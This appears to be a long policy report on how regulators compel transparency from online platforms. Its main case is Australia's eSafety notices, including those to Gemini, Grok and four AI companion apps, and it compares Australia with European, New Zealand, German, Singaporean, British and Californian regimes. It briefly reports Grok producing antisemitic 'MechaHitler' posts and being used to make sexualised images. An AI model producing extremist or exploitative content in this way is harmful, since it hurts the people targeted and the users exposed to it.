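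WhatsApp looks far worse than Teams here and may be worse, but the figures aren't directly comparable because WhatsApp counted people and Microsoft counted files. A banned account that had shared 500 images would be one case on WhatsApp, but the same images could be 500 cases on Teams. WhatsApp also treated an account as reported by users if anyone had reported it in the previous month, even if its own software had found the abuse independently. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so it can't scan messages the way Microsoft can scan attachments in Teams.

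The response times are also hard to compare. eSafety named WhatsApp as the slowest service to deal with user reports, with an estimated median of 27 hours. WhatsApp did not record which report had led to which ban, so it could not measure the full time. It assumed that its automated tools took up to 24 hours to pass a report to a human reviewer, and added 24 hours to the part it could measure. This cautious assumption accounts for all but about three of the 27 hours. Google Meet's global median was more than 99 hours, but it came from a single complicated report.

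A company can also look worse for being thorough. Meta reported that abuse material on Facebook had been available for a median of 162 days before removal, against one minute on Instagram, a difference eSafety called "a stark contrast". Meta explained that sweeps of content going back more than seven years had lengthened the times. If Facebook had not searched its archive, its median would have been better, but the old material would still be there. Discord's median was zero minutes because it blocked slightly more than half of the material it detected before anyone could see it, and the median would still have been zero if the rest had stayed up for months.

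The companies mostly disclosed their methods, and eSafety published the notes, so none of this means that they cheated. But few people read the notes under a chart, and the publicity meant to push companies to improve depends on the headline figures. eSafety could fix part of the problem by specifying the formula as well as the question, although some companies would then have to change how they record their data. A regulator that asked AI developers what share of dangerous requests their models refuse would face the same difficulty, because each developer would choose its own requests and its own definition of a refusal.

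### The companies' side

Answering a notice takes a lot of work. Twitter had five weeks to answer 31 questions, most of them in several parts, about a period of just over a year. In the penalty case, X and eSafety jointly told the court that answering had taken significant time and resources, because the information was sensitive and because of how X stored its data. The judge accepted that this partly explained the breach. He also took into account that the notice was Twitter's first and that the breach was fairly short.

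The law can also stop a company from producing the information. eSafety asked several companies whether they had tested the AI features on their services for the ability to generate child abuse material. Discord and Snap had not, and cited legal barriers. Meta had done some testing, but said its lack of immunity under US federal law limited how far it could go. It would be unreasonable to penalise a company for lacking test results it could get only by risking prosecution.

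Honest answers may also help criminals if published. X's replies contained details of the systems it uses to detect and stop child abuse material, and X asked the court to keep those details confidential. eSafety did not oppose this, and the judge agreed that publication might help offenders get around the systems. eSafety's periodic reports also leave out the specific signals that companies use to spot offenders, and some commercially confidential information.

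This seems right, but it means that the more a company's answer reveals about how its safeguards work, the more likely it is that only eSafety will read it. So eSafety's ability to check answers is very important.

### Checking the answers

eSafety acknowledged in its first periodic report that it had not run technical tests or research to verify every response. It relied on the companies' legal duty to tell the truth, and on what it had learned from about a decade of dealing with them.

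eSafety can detect missing answers reasonably well, and it spotted the gaps in X's reply within eight days. Wrong answers are harder to detect. After eSafety published its October 2023 report, X told it that an answer about detecting livestreamed child abuse had been inaccurate because of "an inadvertent error", and sent a new one. After a March 2025 report on terrorist material, Google supplied more information about its detection tools and pointed out that eSafety had omitted something about its user reporting. In both cases the correction came from the company, after publication. Companies have less reason to look for mistakes that flatter them than to correct mistakes that make them look bad.

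A true answer can also mislead. In the third round, Google said it had received no user reports of child sexual exploitation on Google Messages, in Australia or anywhere else. eSafety noted that users had to report harm through a long and complicated web form, which is a more plausible explanation for the lack of reports than a very safe service.

The weakest answers concern recommender systems. eSafety asked Google, Meta and Snap whether they tested these systems to make sure they did not amplify unlawful or harmful material. All three said yes. The comparison table lists only "Yes" for YouTube, Snapchat, Threads, and the Facebook and Instagram feeds, though eSafety gives some detail about Google and Meta elsewhere. A reader can learn from a "Yes" that the company runs some kind of test, but not how hard the test is, whether the system passed, or what the company did if it failed.

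eSafety's work on the ban on social media accounts for under-16s is a useful contrast, because there it had evidence from outside the companies. Platforms reported that they had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. On its own, that number makes the ban look like a triumph. But early research and community feedback suggested that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen only from 49.7% to 31.3%. eSafety also tried out the platforms' systems itself, and found that some let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

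Even so, the Commissioner thought her powers were too weak. Maguire (2026), in *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*, reported in July that she had told a Senate inquiry eSafety was unlikely to win penalty cases over the ban because it could not make the platforms hand over key documents. The Commissioner supported a bill that would let eSafety collect more information, including from the outside firms that check users' ages.

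In a statement marking ten years in the job, the eSafety Commissioner called for online safety regulators to have the skills and legal powers to examine for themselves how platforms and AI systems operate. She argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She has an interest in saying so, since regulators usually want more power. But no regulator has sent these notices for longer than hers, and the first periodic report supports her argument. eSafety can compel a company to say whether it tests its recommender system, but it would need to run its own tests or see the company's results to find out whether the system sends abuse material to more people.

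## What happened when notices went to AI services

In March 2024 eSafety asked about generative AI in its notices on terrorist material, the same round that Telegram answered 160 days late. Google had to report on its chatbot Gemini, and X on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. eSafety had therefore questioned one frontier developer, Google, before it sent notices to four much smaller AI companion companies in October 2025.

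### Gemini and Grok

Google answered in some detail, telling eSafety that it screened users' prompts, blocked unsafe replies before anyone saw them, and added invisible watermarks to the text and images that Gemini generated. Its answers also showed that it checked images users uploaded to Gemini against known child abuse images but not against known terrorist images, although it ran both checks on YouTube and Google Drive.

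Over 11 months, Google received 258 user reports of suspected terrorist material generated by Gemini, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. It could not say how many of the reports were correct. The 258 came from a wider category of dangerous content, so some may have had nothing to do with terrorism. The figures therefore don't show how often, if ever, Gemini produced such material.

eSafety also asked how Google filtered the data it used to train Gemini. Google replied that it removed child abuse material but deliberately left in some other harmful content, so that the model could recognise such content and respond appropriately. Outsiders would want to know about a decision like that, because a model that has learned to recognise harmful material may also be better at producing it.

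X asked a tribunal to review the notice. It disputed whether the Commissioner could ask specific questions, and whether she could base them on a single topic such as terrorism. The hearing took place in July 2025, days after xAI apologised for antisemitic posts in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘MechaHitler’ could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025), X's expert witness, the economist Chris Berg, said that a language model could not produce terrorist or violent extremist content because only its user could have the necessary intent. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor who gave evidence for eSafety, disagreed, saying that people's intentions shape an AI system throughout its development and citing Musk's changes to Grok's responses as an example.

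Berg's argument matters beyond this case because many definitions of harmful content were written for human authors. If intent must come from the user, a chatbot's praise for a massacre in reply to an innocent question might not meet those definitions.

According to eSafety's summary of the ruling, the tribunal found that the Commissioner can ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations. It sent the decision to give the notice back to eSafety. The ruling allowed eSafety to keep using questionnaires, but its March 2025 report on the round contains no responses from X. More than two years after the notice, eSafety's officials could still tell parliament only that the tribunal had returned the decision.

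eSafety did not wait for the notice when a different problem with Grok appeared. In January 2026 eSafety (2026) said it had received several reports in two weeks about people using Grok to make sexualised or exploitative images, up from almost none. It wrote to X to ask what safeguards would prevent this and satisfy the binding codes and standards. Earlier notices to X about child abuse material had also covered Grok, but for an urgent question eSafety turned to the rules it could enforce.

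### Four AI companion services

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company markets as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of emotional support. On 16 October 2025, eSafety gave notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Character.AI was the largest, with reportedly about 160,000 monthly users in Australia, according to eSafety's announcement. The notices covered July to September 2025 and concerned content involving child sexual exploitation, self-harm, and pornography, including sexual chats with children.

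eSafety asked how each company checked ages, enforced its own rules, staffed its safety work and tested its models. It also asked about training data, and about the tools that screened what users typed (inputs) and what the models produced (outputs). All four companies replied, and eSafety had taken no formal action over any of the replies by mid-April 2026. It published the results on 24 March 2026, in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

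| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Referred users to help after detecting self-harm in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Screened inputs | All models | No tools on 22% of models | No tools on 33% of models for child abuse material, or on 50% for self-harm and pornography | Blocked keywords for child abuse material on 56% of models; nothing for self-harm or pornography |
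| Screened outputs | All relevant models | All relevant models except one that a partner hosted | Some models | No |
| Red-teamed its models | All | All | Some | Some |
| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported child abuse material to authorities | Known material in prompts, but not new material | Did not say that it did | Did not say that it did | Yes, for images in prompts |

The companies mostly relied on users to state their own age, or on app store ratings. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age. Nomi had only seven employees, which helps explain its lack of safety staff. It suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material.

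Character.AI did best on most of these measures, but it also confirmed by far the most reports of harmful content. It confirmed 1,527 reports about child sexual exploitation worldwide, compared with 47 at Chub AI, eight at Chai and two at Nomi. The main reason is probably that it has more users. However, the counts cover only breaches of each company's own terms of service. Chub AI's terms did not specifically mention self-harm, so it had no self-harm breaches to count.

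eSafety also asked how often the companies' screening tools made mistakes. Chub AI did not have error rates for any of its tools. Nomi no longer recorded them for some tools and had never known them for others. Chai rated each tool's error rate as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods did not produce a single error rate, although it did measure how much harmful material its filters caught and how often they were right. The findings show which models had a filter, but not whether the filters worked.

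None of the four companies used any of the AI safety frameworks that eSafety listed. All four did some red-teaming, but Chub AI made no changes as a result during the three months. A regulator therefore learns little from asking whether a company red-teams unless it also asks what the tests found and what the company then fixed.

eSafety did not test the services to verify the answers, and some of its findings are hard to reconcile. It criticised Chai for not directing users to help when it detected self-harm, but also reported Chai's statement that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". Chai may have introduced this after the reporting period, since eSafety lists real-time redirection among its later improvements. The figures for Nomi's outputs contradict each other outright. In one place eSafety states that Nomi did not screen 17% of its models for self-harm, and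 in another that it screened only 17% of them. The full replies aren't public, so a reader can't tell which is right.

An official could have checked some of this in an afternoon by opening an account and typing a message about self-harm, so companion apps are a fairly easy case for verification. Outsiders have no equally simple way to check what a frontier developer found when it tested an unreleased model.

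### The assistants that most children use

With the findings, eSafety published a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 79% had used either an AI companion or an AI assistant (a general-purpose chatbot that might help with homework). Only 8% had used a companion, which eSafety estimates is about 200,000 children across Australia. Of all the children surveyed, 5% had used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, and less than half a percent had used each of Chub AI and Nomi.

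Many children use ordinary AI assistants for the same purposes as AI companions. Of those who had used either, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, such as talking about their feelings or asking for health advice. That is about 43% of all the children surveyed. Even if that group includes every child who had used a companion, at least 35% of the children surveyed must have used an ordinary assistant in this way. The category is broad, and some of these uses, such as asking about a minor injury, need not involve emotional attachment. But the notices did not cover most of the chatbots that children were confiding in.

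eSafety's officials prepared an answer for parliament in case someone asked why ChatGPT and Grok had received no notices in this round. They would cite eSafety's usual criteria and its usual limit of four recipients. They would add that eSafety also considers whether a notice would help a company understand Australian law, and that it could send more notices later. For Grok they could also point to the earlier notice. The answer gives no reason specific to ChatGPT.

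There is a reasonable case for starting with the companion services. Small companies with no safety staff are likely to have worse safeguards than OpenAI, and they publish less about them. eSafety also chose the companion services before doing the survey. But if it had selected services by number of users, ChatGPT would have been an obvious choice, and a notice to OpenAI would have produced a second frontier developer's answers to compare with Google's.

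### What changed afterwards

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed its chat feature for users under 18. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia. Nomi promised further age checks and added a hidden instruction telling its companions to reject child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. eSafety described the age-check improvements and Chub AI's withdrawal as positive developments since the companies received their notices.

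Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before it received its notice, which makes the notices look less important. It was already discussing the Expectations with eSafety, so the prospect of compulsory questions may well have contributed. Publicity cannot explain the block, because eSafety had published nothing about the company's answers. eSafety sent the notice anyway, since Chub AI could have returned. Before it left, the service had told some Australians that the law in their country restricted certain content and had advised them to use a VPN, software that hides a user's location, so it probably didn't leave out of embarrassment.

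When eSafety announced the notices, it had also recently registered new binding rules, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026. Under the codes, a companion chatbot must either be unable to generate sexually explicit material or use appropriate age checks to keep children away from it. Companies must also provide crisis and mental health information. The maximum penalty for breaching a direction to comply with the codes is 60 times the maximum for failing to answer a notice.

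Chai told eSafety that free access in Australia had ended "as of March 8th, 2026", the day before the codes took effect. The codes are a much more likely reason for that date than the notice Chai had received almost five months earlier. Apple, which did not receive one of these notices, announced stricter age checks for adult apps in its Australian app store in February 2026. Requiring a subscription, as Chai now does, is a weak age check, although it may deter children without a bank card.

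Lawsuits in the United States explain Character.AI's changes at least as well as the Australian notice does. Parents had been suing the company since 2024, in one case over the suicide of a 14-year-old. In late October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and not only in Australia. Claims over children's deaths in its home country gave it a stronger reason to act than a questionnaire from an overseas regulator. The Australian codes may still have influenced when and how it introduced age checks in Australia.

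The smaller repairs, such as Nomi's hidden instruction and Chai's improved system for user reports, are the changes most likely to have come from the notices. When a company has to write down that it does nothing about a problem, someone there has to notice it. But the same companies were preparing for the codes, which may also have prompted these repairs.

The notices gave eSafety a detailed picture of each service just before it could start enforcing the codes. Two of the worst findings were about age checks and crisis support, which had become legal obligations about two weeks before eSafety published the findings. A third was about reporting child abuse material, which eSafety says older binding standards already require AI companion companies to do. eSafety said it would use the findings when it enforced the codes.

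The notices concentrated on explicit content and self-harm, and covered emotional dependence much less. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that lower house members later amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill to extend its definition of harm to chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of people. Children could still use chatbots under the amendment, but online services would have to protect them from this kind of design.

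### A product and the model behind it

eSafety's questions went further into the technology than the phrase "online safety" suggests. The companion companies had to say how many models they used, where the models came from, and how they filtered the data for training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a task). Three of the four were using customers' past conversations for fine-tuning. But eSafety asked about training in order to find out whether harmful content went in and might come out again. It did not ask whether a model could help someone hack a power grid or design a pathogen. It also did not ask how well the companies protected their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy, or how their own staff used the models internally.

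These omissions were sensible for a companion app, but in a notice to a frontier developer they would leave out most of what matters. eSafety could not simply add the missing questions because, after the tribunal's ruling, each question must relate to the Expectations, which concern the safety of people using online services. eSafety could probably ask whether a chatbot blocks bomb-making advice for terrorists, since the 2024 notices defined terrorist material to include instructions for violence with a political aim. A question about whether a foreign intelligence agency could steal a model would be much harder to connect to the Expectations.

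A product regulator and a model regulator need different information even when they ask about the same risk. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request for help with a biological weapon because a separate filter catches them. That can satisfy the product regulator, since no user receives the advice, but the model regulator also has to know what the model could do without the filter, because someone who stole the weights could run it that way. Most of the safeguards in the companion findings, such as blocked keywords and output screening, are filters of this kind.

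What a regulator can learn also depends on which company it asks. About two thirds of Nomi's models were commercial models it had not modified, and all of Chub AI's came from versions that members of online communities had adapted and shared. eSafety accepted that companies using other people's models may not know what data went into them. Chai relied on a partner to host one of its models and run the safety checks on it. A regulator that wants to know how a model was made has to ask the developer, which may have no product of its own in Australia.

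Withdrawal would also have different consequences for frontier AI. When Chub AI blocked Australian users, it removed most of the risk that eSafety was worried about, at least for children without a VPN. If a frontier developer did the same, Australians would lose access to its chatbot, but a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack an Australian hospital.

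## Similar regimes in other countries and their compliance records

Australia is unusual in making its safety standard optional but requiring companies to answer the regulator's questions about it. Most governments that have tried to make online platforms safer have made both the standard and the answers voluntary, or both compulsory. Their compliance records help show how much difference compulsion makes.

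| Regime | Must companies meet the standard? | Must they report? | Who checks the reports? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Expectations, since 2022 | No | Yes, if eSafety sends a notice | eSafety, mostly without its own tests | Most companies answered, with gaps |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 to June 2025 | No | Members only | Outside researchers | Incomplete answers on more than half of the measures in 2023 |
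| The same code, since July 2025 | No, but it helps regulators judge compliance with a binding law | Members only | Independent auditors | Platforms cut their commitments by 31% before the audits began |
| Australia's disinformation code, since 2021 | No | Members only | The media regulator and an independent reviewer | Patchy figures, few of them comparable over time |
| New Zealand's online safety code, since 2022 | No | Members only | An independent reviewer and an oversight committee | All five founding members still listed |
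| Germany's NetzDG, 2017 to 2024 | Yes | Yes | Federal Office of Justice | A fine for Facebook for under-reporting complaints |
| Singapore's online safety code, since 2023 | Yes | Yes | The regulator, with its own tests | Serious weaknesses at X and TikTok |
| UK Online Safety Act, since 2023 | Yes | Yes, for the largest services | Ofcom | Too early for a record of transparency reports |
| California's AB 587, since 2022 | It set none | Yes | State attorney general | An appeals court blocked the main reporting duty |

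### The European disinformation code

Google, Facebook, Twitter and others agreed to the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The first version was vague, and a stronger one replaced it in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. For most measures, companies had to describe what they had done, supply figures, or both, on a shared template. The largest platforms reported every six months. But joining was voluntary, and signatories could choose which measures to accept.

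Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really*, scored the first reports under the stronger code, a total of 859 pages that five companies published in early 2023. Two people separately graded the response to each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), and the lead authors settled any disagreements. The average score was 1.9. Written answers were incomplete for 55% of measures, and figures were missing or unsuitable for 64% of the measures that required them.

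Some answers did not address the question. When asked how it improved users' media literacy, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers were hard to believe. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was about 5%, roughly 750 times as high. Microsoft counted the fake accounts on LinkedIn that followed somebody, which is a poor measure of the number of fake followers because one account can follow thousands of pages.

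Political advertising received the highest score of any subject, 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of the measures on it because they banned political adverts. Mündges and Park graded the reports for completeness, which they warn does not guarantee accuracy, and did not test whether the bans worked.

The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, went further by trying to verify what companies had reported. Botan and Meyer led its evaluation of the reports for the first half of 2024, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Reviewers rated four companies on eight commitments. Of the 32 ratings, four were "high", 16 were "partial" and 12 were "low". Microsoft received "low" for all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer note that its services carry different risks from a social network's.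 They also surveyed 91 experts, who were generally unimpressed. Botan and Meyer concluded that without stronger enforcement the code risked being "performative rather than impactful".

By then the EU had decided to give the code more legal weight. The Digital Services Act, the EU's binding law on online platforms, requires the largest services to reduce risks, including those to elections and public debate. In February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under that law, effective 1 July 2025. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check every year whether members keep their commitments, and the code is a benchmark for whether they have met their legal duty to reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

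Before this took effect, the companies withdrew from some of the commitments they had signed. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the measures they signed up to in 2022 and 2025. The average number of measures per service fell by 31%, from about 77 to 53. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64%, and every platform dropped the commitment to help fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers requesting data.

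| Company | Average score for the first reports (Mündges and Park) | Ratings for early 2024 (Botan and Meyer) | Cut in measures accepted, by service (Democracy Reporting International) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | 21% to 39% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 6 partial, 2 low | 9% to 15% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 2 high, 6 partial | 37% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 8 low | 53% to 57% |
| Twitter (now X) | 1.0 | Left in May 2023 | Left in May 2023 |

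Google earned its two "high" ratings for working with fact-checkers and using their work in its products. In 2025 it withdrew from every fact-checking measure for Search and YouTube, calling them neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". Google had the best record on this commitment but was still free to abandon it a few months later. YouTube and Google Search also dropped a measure that required them to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems.

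One reason LinkedIn gave was that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague to audit. That is a fair worry for a company about to be judged on them, although Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is more specific than the law it now supports. LinkedIn also said that fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risks, but its own 2024 risk assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high.

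Companies probably made some of the cuts because audits were approaching, which gave them a reason to promise less. Politics may explain other cuts. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta still kept most of its fact-checking commitments in Europe, but warned that it might review them. TikTok made some of its fact-checking commitments conditional on other companies keeping theirs.

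Fact-checkers were angrier about the reports than the academics were. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) said in its review of the code that some companies had misrepresented their policies to look compliant (EFCSN, 2024). In *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), it complained that platforms which had ignored commitments for years were now formally dropping them while still presenting themselves as members. EFCSN's members have a stake in this, since the code commits platforms to financially sustainable cooperation with fact-checkers. But *Accountability in name only* (2026) points out that fact-checkers also give policymakers evidence about what platforms do. When a platform stops working with them, the regulator may lose one of the few outside sources for checking the platform's report.

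Members published their first reports under the new status in March 2026, covering July to December 2025.

### Industry codes in Australia and New Zealand

Alongside the Expectations, Australia has a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation that works quite differently. The industry association DIGI introduced it in 2021 at the government's request. Members publish annual reports. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, reads them and tells the government how well the code is working, but cannot enforce it.

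By their fourth round of reports, the companies had made no discernible progress towards choosing performance indicators, despite repeated requests from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). ACMA's *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024) describes the data as patchy and concludes that Australians "cannot be confident that platforms are delivering on code commitments".

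When a company sets its own measure, it can change what it counts, which makes its figures hard to compare across years. YouTube reported removing about 2,000 Australian videos for misinformation in 2022 and about 20,000 in 2023. However, it had started to include videos removed as spam or scams, and did not explain the change, so the increase is not good evidence of either more misinformation or better enforcement. Meta's figure fell from 180,000 items in 2021 to 9,700 in 2023, but it appeared to cover only health misinformation, and platforms were relaxing their COVID-19 rules during those years.

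Reporting improved only modestly after that. The eight members supplied 170 sets of figures in their 2025 reports, 117 of them specific to Australia, according to ACMA's *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation* (2025). Only 27 of those covered three years or more. Microsoft, the weakest performer in the European evaluation, supplied 25 of the 27, and so provided most of the data that could show a trend in Australia. Redbubble, an online marketplace, supplied the other two. Google supplied 60 sets, more than any other member, but none covered three years.

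ACMA (2025) said in its press release for the same report that support for outside fact-checking appeared to be stalling. Brookes reported in *Big tech's platform fact checking 'stalling' in Australia* that about three million fewer Facebook and Instagram posts in Australia carried a fact-checker's warning label in 2024 than in 2023. In its fifth report, ACMA still found gaps in standard measures and in the comparability of Australian data, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*. By then the code had seven members, down from nine in mid-2024.

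X was not one of the nine because DIGI had removed it in 2023, after an independent complaints committee upheld a complaint from the advocacy group Reset Australia. Expulsion is the harshest penalty a voluntary code can impose, but it also ended X's duty to report.

ACMA saw this weakness early and in 2021 asked for powers to make companies keep records and to enforce industry codes, a request set out in the Parliament of Australia's *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers*. The government introduced a bill in September 2024 but abandoned it that November because it could not get it through the Senate. This removed the threat of legislation under which companies had been reporting for more than three years.

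New Zealand's code covers a wider range of harms, including child abuse, bullying, hate speech and misinformation. Meta, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Twitter helped write it with Netsafe, an online safety organisation, and signed it in 2022, according to Scoop's *Independent Human Rights Report Highlights Ways To Improve Online Safety Code* (2023). An industry association administers it. Under Tech New Zealand's *Aotearoa New Zealand Code of Practice for Online Safety and Harms* (2022), members report every year and the public can complain about breaches, but not about individual posts.

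An independent reviewer checks members' claims, and a company can correct a problem or explain why it disagrees before publication. The oversight committee can recommend that the administrator name a company publicly or end its membership (NZTech's *Public submission report* (2022)). The committee's independence has been in doubt. Netsafe's chief executive chaired the committee and a Meta employee was a member "in an independent capacity" at the time of the Human Rights Commission's *How to improve the Aotearoa New Zealand Code of Practice*.

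When the code began, Mandy Henk, who ran the non-profit Tohatoha NZ, called it "a weak attempt to preempt regulation" (Arab News' *Tech giants to self-regulate in reducing harmful content in New Zealand*). All five founders are still on Tech New Zealand's published list, including X, which withdrew from the European code and was removed from the Australian one. X's presence suggests that members have to do very little to stay in, although full membership could also be a sign of success.

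### Binding reports in Germany, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, in 2017. Large social networks had to delete clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months on how it had handled them.

In its first report under the German law, for the first half of 2018, Facebook counted complaints about 1,704 pieces of content, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook's count was low because it included only complaints made through a special form, which was hard to find, and left out those made through the ordinary report button. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting. Facebook maintained that its report was lawful and that the law was unclear.

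The Office punished Facebook for publishing a misleading number, which eSafety has not managed to do with any company. It helped that the law required Facebook's rivals to publish the same statistic, because the comparison made Facebook's figure look implausible as soon as the reports came out. The case also shows that mandatory reporting gives companies an incentive to make complaining harder, since that lowers the total they must publish. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of the German Act in 2024.

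Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), goes further by testing services' safety measures itself after reading their annual reports. Its code has bound six services since July 2023: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and the local forum HardwareZone. In one test, IMDA's "mystery shoppers" report posts that break a platform's own rules and see how the platform responds.

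In 2024, every service except HardwareZone acted properly on about half or fewer of the valid complaints it received. IMDA published the results, and in 2025 five of the six services improved, to between 54% and 93%. TikTok fell from 39% to 25%, according to IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025* (2025).

IMDA also looked for illegal material that platforms should have found themselves. It detected 33 cases of child sexual exploitation material on X in 2024 and gave X its analysis of the warning signs, such as coded words. In 2025 it found 73 more cases with the same characteristics. It also found 17 cases of terrorist content on TikTok. Users had reported some of them, and TikTok had replied that the content broke no rules. IMDA sent both companies letters of caution and now requires them to attend regular meetings about their progress. It may take stronger action if they fail to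 improve.

The numbers are small, and IMDA may have got better at searching from one year to the next, but no company could have included them in its own report.

Even under Singapore's binding code, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube could not provide data on how well and how quickly they dealt with user reports. YouTube said it did not collect the data, much as it had told eSafety. Instagram reported, without explanation, that removals under its child endangerment policy had tripled, from 4,712 to 14,700. The increase could mean that abuse had spread or Instagram had become better at finding it. When IMDA asked, all the services explained the large changes in their figures, citing new detection tools, stricter policies and newly identified kinds of harmful content.

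The United Kingdom has the closest equivalent to eSafety's notices. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the regulator Ofcom must send a transparency notice every year to each service on a register of the largest and riskiest platforms. The notice specifies what to disclose, which can include how algorithms affect the spread of illegal content. Each company publishes its own report, and Ofcom publishes a summary. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to comply up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, a far heavier penalty than companies face under eSafety's notices.

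Ofcom has to complete the register before it can send the notices. In 2024 it was already consulting on how to use them, as ACMA noted, but the register was then delayed, partly because of a court challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation. Ofcom's revised timetable scheduled the register for July 2026, so there has not been time for a series of reports to compare with eSafety's.

Ofcom's other information powers offer a better guide for now. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million under older rules for video platforms. Ofcom had asked how many people used TikTok's parental controls, for a report comparing platforms. TikTok supplied inaccurate figures and took months to correct them. In March 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million. The company had told Ofcom that its facial age check challenged anyone who appeared under 23, when the threshold was 20.

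Both companies had reported the errors themselves, as happened in Australia, but Ofcom also imposed a substantial fine. That gives companies more reason to answer carefully, though it may also make them slower to report their errors. Some companies refuse to answer at all. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its information requests, and 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

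### The constitutional limit in the United States

California came closest to Australia's combination of voluntary conduct and compulsory reporting. AB 587, which the governor signed in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least US$100 million to publish their terms of service and report to the state attorney general twice a year. It did not tell them what to remove. Companies had to report whether and how their terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, how they enforced any such rules, and how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. The maximum penalty was US$15,000 per violation per day.

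X sued in September 2023, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak about controversial subjects and using publicity to pressure it into removing lawful posts. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it, but courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. A district judge applied that lenient test in December 2023 and let the law stand for the time being.

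In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It accepted that terms of service are commercial speech, but reasoned that a company forced to say whether it regards a category of posts as racism or misinformation is giving an opinion on a contested political question. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. California would probably fail this test because it could have required less, for example by asking whether a company moderated a category of speech without making the company define that category in public.

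This ruling was preliminary, and California settled in February 2025 without a trial. The state agreed that the law's provisions on content categories were unenforceable, but the duty to publish terms of service survived. California also paid about US$345,000 towards X's legal costs.

The ruling puts at risk requirements that companies define politically contested categories, explain how they apply those categories, or report statistics sorted by them. Requirements that companies assess the harm their own products may cause are also at risk. Less than three weeks earlier, the same court had blocked a different California law that required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Companies had to give those assessments only to the attorney general, on request and in confidence, so a court may block a reporting requirement even if the answers are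 not made public.

Questions about plain facts are safer. Many of eSafety's are of this kind, such as whether a company scans a particular service for known child abuse images. Its 2023 notice to X about online hate would be much harder to defend in California. (The First Amendment restrains American governments, so eSafety can go on asking American companies whatever Australian law allows.)

For frontier AI, the distinction matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. A state could more safely ask whether and when a developer tested a model before release than what the developer considers "harmful manipulation" or how dangerous it believes its model to be. *X Corp. v. Bonta* did not settle whether an assessment of weapons risks counts as ordinary product safety information. A court might still treat it that way, since such an assessment is much less political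 than a definition of racism.

### What compulsion adds

Twitter provides the clearest comparison between voluntary and compulsory reporting. In early 2023 it left sections blank in both its report under the voluntary European code and its reply to eSafety's compulsory notice. In May 2023 it withdrew from the European code, so it no longer had to report under it. That month it also sent eSafety the missing answers, and three years later a court fined it for the delay.

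Telegram received a similar pair of requests in 2024. It answered eSafety's compulsory notice, but very late. In April ACMA sent a voluntary request asking how Telegram was handling misinformation about two stabbing attacks in Sydney. Neither Telegram nor X is among the 11 companies that ACMA lists as having replied. X also challenged an eSafety notice from that year instead of answering it.

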